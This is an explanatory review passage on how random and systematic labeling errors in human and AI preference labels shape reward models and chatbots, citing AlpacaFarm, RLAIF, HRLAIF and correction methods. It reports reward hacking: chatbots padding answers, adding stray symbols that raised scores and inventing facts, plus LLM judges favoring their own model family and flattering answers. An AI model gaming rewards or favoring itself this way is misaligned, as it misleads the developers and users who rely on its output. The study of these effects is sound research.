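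The experiment tested technical jargon, which can make an answer sound expert, but didn't directly test a confident tone. In the training sample, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

Models and people differed most clearly on a few biases, including flattery. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A majority vote among the three models would usually still favor the more flattering version.

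### A model's own outputs

Testing whether judges favor their own model family is difficult because that family may write better answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers, using four open model families from 2024. For example, answers from the Yi family won 49.7% of comparisons when a Yi model judged, but 42.1% when models from the other three families judged, counting conflicting verdicts as half a win. Across the four families, the average advantage from being judged by the same family was 6.7 percentage points.

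Judges' preference for text from their own model family has no human equivalent, but human choices can help check whether answer quality explains it. Accounting for which answer two human raters preferred didn't reduce the preference. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, word for word, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%.

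The newer judges that Burkert and colleagues tested favored translations from their own exact model by only 0.035 points on the five-point scale. The task may have left less room for favoritism, because the judges compared the meaning of two English sentences and were told to ignore style.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should measure how much more often a judge favors its own bad answer than an equally bad answer from a similar model.

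### When agreement and panels help

Agreement between judges is still informative despite these shared errors, because judges also agree when they are all right. On Kohli's sentence pairs, unanimous verdicts matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for split verdicts. Developers with a limited budget for human labels could therefore send the split cases to people first. They would still miss the 9.1% of unanimous verdicts that were wrong, far more than the roughly 0.02% expected from independent judges.

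Panels can also protect against choosing a poor judge. On the sentence pairs, the nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy, while their majority vote scored 72.0%. The best single judge nearly matched the panel on those pairs, at 71.8%, and beat it on the preference pairs, 95.5% to 92.7%. But a developer without reliable labels can't tell which judge is best, so the panel is a reasonable choice in that case.

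Weak judges can make a panel less accurate than its best judge even if the judges' errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 87% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weak models and shared errors may both have contributed to this gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there is no way to tell which one from a majority vote.

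Using judges from different model families helps most when their biases differ. If a Qwen judge favors Qwen's answers and a Yi judge favors Yi's, the two preferences partly cancel when Qwen's answers are compared with Yi's. In tests by Burkert and colleagues, averaging judges from three companies cut the advantage for a judge's own company from about 0.03 points to about 0.01. Averaging would not reduce a preference for flattery that all three judges share.

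Averaging also removes the random error of individual judges. From the correlations in the translation study, we estimate that one judge would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three linguists, compared with 0.78 for the three judges together. Adding more judges of the same kind would raise the correlation to only about 0.79. Kohli suggests that mixed panels of people and models might give more independent judgments, but hasn't tested them.

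## What training does with random and with systematic labeling errors

Majority votes, order swaps and mixed panels all leave some errors in the labels used to train a reward model. How much harm these errors do depends on whether they are random or systematic.

### Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it

Suppose labelers would choose answer X over answer Y with probability P, but accidents flip a share e of all labels. X then gets the label when the labeler prefers X and no accident happens, or when the labeler prefers Y and one does:

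recorded preference for X = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If 25% of labels are randomly flipped, an 80% preference for X becomes 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65%. X still wins most comparisons, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but its lead in reward score falls from about 1.4 points to 0.6.

More labels can make up for the loss. Telling a 65% preference from a coin flip takes about six times as many labels as telling an 80% preference from one. Developers who know the flip rate can also run the formula backward, since (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.5 gives the original 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model:

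corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed) / (1 − 2e)

The loss is the number that training lowers. The subtraction removes the average effect of the flips, but dividing by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, magnifies the remaining random variation. At a flip rate of 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels are pure noise and the preference can't be recovered from them.

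Nobody knows the true flip rate for matters of taste. The guide puts most real rates between 5% and 20%, while *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated 39% for Anthropic's public set of human-labeled chats. Labelers also tend to disagree more on ambiguous requests, so a correction that assumes one rate for every pair would correct too much on the clear pairs and too little on the ambiguous ones.

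### Systematic errors become part of the reward

Now suppose labelers act as if the longer answer deserved an extra point. When two answers are equally good, they pick the longer one about 73% of the time, and a reward model that fits their labels scores it one point higher. Ten times as many labels from the same people would make the estimate of that gap more precise, but the gap would still be one point, not zero. Correcting for flipped labels wouldn't help either, because nobody can tell from the labels alone whether labelers favor length itself or the longer answers are better.

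Training then moves the chatbot toward answers that earn the extra point. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and length vary independently, and a standard deviation of length adds half as much to the score as a standard deviation of quality. The best-scoring of 16 answers will be about 1.6 standard deviations above average in quality and 0.8 above average in length. Reinforcement learning favors high-scoring answers over many rounds, and it may increase length much more easily than quality.

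Even a small bias could matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases caused by raters' condition while they work, and gives the example of a preference shifting from 50% to 53%. That shift corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.12 points, but training against the reward model can make the bias more visible in the chatbot's answers. This argument is based on the formula for preferences, not on measurements.

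Random errors can have a similar effect when labels are scarce. If they happen to favor answers that open with a compliment, the reward model may learn to score compliments highly. That mistake is then just as fixed as one learned from a labeler's bias, and the chatbot can exploit it in the same way. Unlike a mistake learned from bias, though, it would shrink with more labels.

Training can go so far that the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, which developers call overoptimization. They can limit it by penalizing the model for moving away from the original chatbot and by stopping training early.

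### Noisy and consistent labels in AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether noisy labels cause overoptimization. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small language model, on 10,000 example answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. They collected three sets of labels for the pairs, from 16 crowd workers who had done well on a qualifying test, from a pool of 13 simulated annotators (different prompts for three OpenAI models), and from a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0. For training, they flipped 25% of the simulated pool's labels at random.

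To measure variability, the researchers checked how often one label for a pair differed from the majority of three others. The human figure includes differences between people as well as each person's own noise. Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt still varied a little at temperature 0, perhaps because the researchers randomized the order of the answers.

They then optimized chatbots more and more strongly against each reward model, either by running more steps of reinforcement learning or by choosing the best answer from a larger set. The graders compared the chatbots' answers with those from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

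| Labels for training | Label differed from majority of three | Grader | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 35% | Crowd workers | Yes |
| 13 prompts, 25% of labels flipped | 43% | The same 13 prompts, no flips | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% | The same GPT-4 prompt | No |

The win rate rose and then fell with both human labels and flipped labels, even as the reward score kept rising. With labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate didn't fall.

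A further test using best-of-n sampling identified the flips as the main cause of overoptimization. Win rates kept rising with the 13 prompts without flips, and adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt was enough to make them decline. Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization.

The lack of a decline in the GPT-4 run is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 both supplied the labels and graded the results. If GPT-4 favors padded answers, the reward model learns to score them highly, the chatbot learns to write them, and GPT-4 counts each one as a win. The run shows that the reward model still predicted GPT-4's preferences as the chatbot was optimized against it, but not whether people would have continued to like the answers.

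Dubois and colleagues therefore had people compare some of the chatbots with Davinci003:

| Chatbot | Wins, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 55% |
| Best of 16 answers, reward model from human labels | 51% |
| Reinforcement learning on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning on flipped labels from 13 prompts | 43% |

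Each figure has a standard error of just under two points, so the seven-point gap between consistent and noisy AI labels is fairly clear. After training on the noisy labels, the chatbot did no better with human judges than it had before any preference training. This is the experiment's best evidence that consistency helps.

The human labels still produced the best chatbot, though they varied more than three times as much as GPT-4's. This may be because they reflected what the graders wanted, even with their random errors. But the five-point gap is only about two standard errors, and the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot was ten times as strong in the run on human labels as in the runs on the simulated pool's labels.

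The human comparison has a problem similar to the one with GPT-4's grading. The graders were crowd workers like those who supplied the training labels, so any bias the two groups shared would favor the chatbot trained on human labels. These workers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, compared with 64% for the simulated pool.

Answers got longer during training. Their average length rose from 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on human labels, and to 863 after 80 steps on simulated ones. In the human-label run, the average had fallen to 496 characters by step 200.

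Some of the added length was useful. When asked for common causes of stress, the original chatbot only listed them, while the trained one explained each cause. But longer answers also gave the chatbot more chances to make things up. When asked who made Berlin, the original chatbot credited the German people. After training on human labels, it called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor, and after training on simulated labels, it said the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium".

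### What random noise does to the reward model

Random errors also did harm in later experiments, but the usual accuracy tests can miss it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's human-labeled chats after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at 16% flips for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

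The flip formula explains why label flips affect the two measures differently. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, and on average a flip rate below 50% doesn't change that. But flips do shrink the lead: a 25% flip rate cuts it in half when the two answers are close, and by more when one is far ahead.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems more reassuring, but it used accuracy as its measure. It trained a reward model on noisy versions of HelpSteer2, a set of human preference labels, and tested it on two benchmarks. With 25% random noise, the model picked the better answer 80.4% and 65.5% of the time, close to its results without noise. When all the labels were random, accuracy fell to about chance, at 53.2% and 45.2%.

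When the score gap is smaller, other factors can have more influence on the score. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.39 with 50% flips. Labels randomly flipped half the time carry no information about which answer is preferred, but the model trained on them still tended to score longer answers higher, which is a systematic error.

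Wu also tested how such reward models affect a chatbot's output. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from increasingly large subsets. A reward model trained on the unaltered labels then graded the selected answers. As the flip rate rose, the benefit of choosing from more answers shrank, and at 50% it disappeared. Each reward model's scores for its own selections rose in every case, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. Because a reward model graded the answers rather than people, the test wouldn't reveal a bias in the original labels.

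The damage depended heavily on which pairs were mislabeled. Wu reversed every label on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the reward models largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly erased what they had learned. That is worrying because real labelers make most of their mistakes on close pairs. But reversing every label in a group is a systematic error within that group, and an annotator who guesses on close pairs would do less damage.

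### Chatbots trained on human labels and on AI labels

Lee and colleagues made the most direct comparison of AI and human labels. They trained otherwise similar chatbots on human labels and on labels from PaLM 2, then had people judge the results. The table compares the trained chatbots with the model they started from.

| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
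| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers that people rated harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's match with new human labels, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's match with new human labels, helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Reward model's match with new human labels, harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

In a direct comparison of summaries, people preferred the chatbot trained on AI labels 50% of the time, or 47% after a correction for length. The correction estimates how people's choices depend on relative length and then predicts the result for summaries of equal length. Lee and colleagues call this method imperfect. The three-point change is surprisingly large, given that the two chatbots' summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters. On helpfulness, the chatbot trained on AI labels won 52% of direct comparisons,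 or 50% after the correction.

The starting model's answers were harmless 64% of the time. Training on AI labels raised that rate twice as much as training on human labels did.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, but the chatbots they trained did as well or better. This may be partly because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could score well by learning those annotators' habits. Random errors in the human labels could also have made the chatbots trained with them worse. Lee and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but they concluded that accuracy on held-out labels may not reflect how useful a reward model is.

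They also found that much worse labels did little damage in one case. A chatbot trained on summary labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, which agreed with people far less often than the largest did, beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, compared with 71% for one trained on the largest model's labels. Averaging over both orders of each pair had turned much of the small model's position bias into weak labels near 50–50, which can harm a reward model less than confidently wrong labels.

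Some of the loss comes from the reward model rather than the labeler. When the same small model scored each new answer directly during training, people preferred the resulting chatbot's summaries 60% of the time over those from the chatbot trained with a reward model, or 56% after correcting for length.

Overoptimization is still possible with AI labels. Lee and colleagues picked a good stopping point for each chatbot using an LLM judge and their own reading of a dozen examples. They also deleted stray symbols that the trained chatbots had begun adding to the ends of summaries, possibly because the symbols earned higher scores.

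### Where plain AI labels fell short

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that people can prefer an answer that fails to do what they asked. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chatbot on labels from ChatGPT, then asked people which of two answers they preferred and whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Chatbot | Preferred to the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
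|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.9% |
| Plain AI labels, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Plain AI labels, middle of training | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Plain AI labels, late in training | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| AI labels checked against answer keys | 56.9% | 65.0% |

Midway through training, plain AI labels had made the chatbot more popular but less useful. In one example, a user asked for the line that follows a phrase from a classical Chinese poem. The starting model gave the line, while the trained chatbot quoted a long passage and added a partly wrong explanation.

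The labels explain the change. ChatGPT's choices matched people's on 78% of open questions, but only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, about as often as a coin flip would. It favored detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong.

To fix the labels, the researchers first had ChatGPT compare each final answer with an answer key. Correct answers then automatically ranked above incorrect ones, and ChatGPT judged only the reasoning behind the correct ones. Pairs of incorrect answers counted as ties and had no effect on training. Agreement with people's choices rose to 80% on math and 82% on multiple choice. The labeling cost rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per request, but the method requires questions with an answer key.

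The human evaluation covered 240 requests, so the fall from 62.9% to 58.3% is a difference of 11 answers, and the rise from 62.9% to 65.0% is a difference of five. Chance could account for much of either change. The benchmark results are firmer. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, math and coding had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with plain AI labels but hadn't changed with the checked ones. With further training, scores fell with both.

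Better labels for a subject didn't always improve a chatbot's performance in it. The chatbot trained on plain labels improved somewhat on a math benchmark, while the one trained on checked labels didn't. The checked labels seem to have done more to prevent a general decline than to improve math performance.

### Whether training enlarges a bias

A reward model could reproduce a labeler's bias, reduce it or exaggerate it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found examples of exaggeration when they compared reward models with people on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Across the five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, which means they slightly disliked it, and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

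Results for individual features varied widely around the average. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs testing vagueness and more than half of those testing jargon, but they matched people's preference for structure and chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did. So training had exaggerated some preferences but not all. These reward models learned from a mixture of data sets, and a few thousand natural labels aren't enough to show exactly which feature of the data caused each preference.

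The researchers reduced some of the biases by adding training pairs in which a good answer beat a worse one rewritten to be vaguer, longer or heavier in jargon. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, and their general accuracy stayed about the same. But the same training raised disagreement from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored either too strongly before, so a developer has to know which biases a reward model has before trying to remove them.

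A labeler's preferences can also carry over to the chatbot. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of chatbots, each on material from a different "teacher" model, and had both teachers judge the results. Their score measures how far a chatbot's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average across the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If a chatbot wins 60% of the time with its own teacher and 40% with the other, its average is 50%, and its score is 20% because 60 is 20% more than 50.

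The average advantage was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 wrote the example answers for training, and 5.2% when they only labeled preference pairs for DPO training. Labeling thus seems to pass on less of a model's preferences than writing the answers does, but the comparison used only one pair of teachers and one student model. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as teachers, even training on their writing produced an advantage close to zero, perhaps because the two prefer similar answers. If so, having one grade the other's student wouldn't reveal their shared bias.

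The 5.2% figure shows that a bias passed from labeler to chatbot, but not that it grew in the process. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which use much simpler tasks, suggest that a judge's labels or scores can pass on traits with no obvious connection to the answers it judges.

Some systematic errors barely affect the reward model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also tested a systematic shift in its graded labels, and accuracy stayed stable, probably because a shift of the whole scale doesn't depend on the text of the answers and so gives the reward model no feature to reward. A bias toward length or flattery is different because the reward model can detect both in the text.

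### Using people to check AI labels

Combining human labels with AI labels doesn't necessarily help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, the resulting chatbot beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons. With human labels alone it won 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Simple pooling counts each AI label as much as each human label, so the AI's systematic errors remain in the training data.

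Wu's experiment supports having people label the pairs on which LLM judges disagree, since errors on close pairs did the most damage. But people often contradict themselves on close pairs too, so each pair probably needs several human labels.

Having annotators explain their choices is also not enough. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then justify each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as if the person had picked it. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. LLM judges have a related weakness. When an experimenter pressed them to abandon their earlier choice, the median model did so 91% of the time.

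Finding the pairs on which the AI is confidently wrong requires human labels on a random sample. Those labels can also correct rates calculated from the AI's labels. Suppose an AI labeler prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People label a random 200 of them and prefer the longer answer in 60%, while the AI prefers it in 71% of the same 200. The AI's rate in the sample is 11 points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs is 70 − 11 = 59%.

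Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It removes the AI's bias on average, but its precision depends on how often the AI agrees with people. If they differ on 15% of the 200 pairs, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 points for the human sample alone. If they differ on 25%, the corrected figure is no more precise than the human sample. PaLM 2 differed from human annotators on 22% to 31% of pairs, so a full correction would have added little precision. Giving the AI labels less weight preserves some of the benefit.

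*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training. At each step, the method compares the adjustments computed from human labels and from AI labels on the same items, and uses the difference to correct what it learns from the larger AI-labeled set. Earlier versions were designed to remove the bias completely. Frankel and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, the random error can't fall below a floor set by the number of human labels, however many AI labels the developer adds, unless the AI's errors follow a special pattern.

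Their method accepts some bias in exchange for less random error. When AI labels are plentiful, the best share of the bias to remove is:

share removed = bias² / (bias² + random error²)

In the example above, where the bias is 11 points and the fully corrected estimate has a random error of 2.7, the formula would remove about 94% of the bias. If the bias were only 2 points, it would remove about 35%, because a full correction would add more random error than the bias it removed. In practice nobody knows the bias exactly, so the method estimates it during training. It relied almost entirely on the AI's labels when the AI labeler was accurate, and used a mixture when the labeler was biased. Frankel and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier correction methods when human labels were scarce, in tests on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

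Human labels can also correct a judge that favors chatbots trained on its own output. Li, Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones and found that GPT-4 wrongly favored such a chatbot more often than it wrongly rejected it, a gap of 17.8 percentage points. Changing the prompt didn't reduce this gap, but adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a held-out set cut it to 7.3 points.

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so if the people in the sample also favor padded answers, the corrections will move the AI's labels toward that preference. Lee and colleagues recommend using trained experts who follow strict rules when a model will be used in fields such as medicine and law. In other fields, an answer key or a factual check can catch errors that people and models share, as it did for the math and multiple-choice labels.
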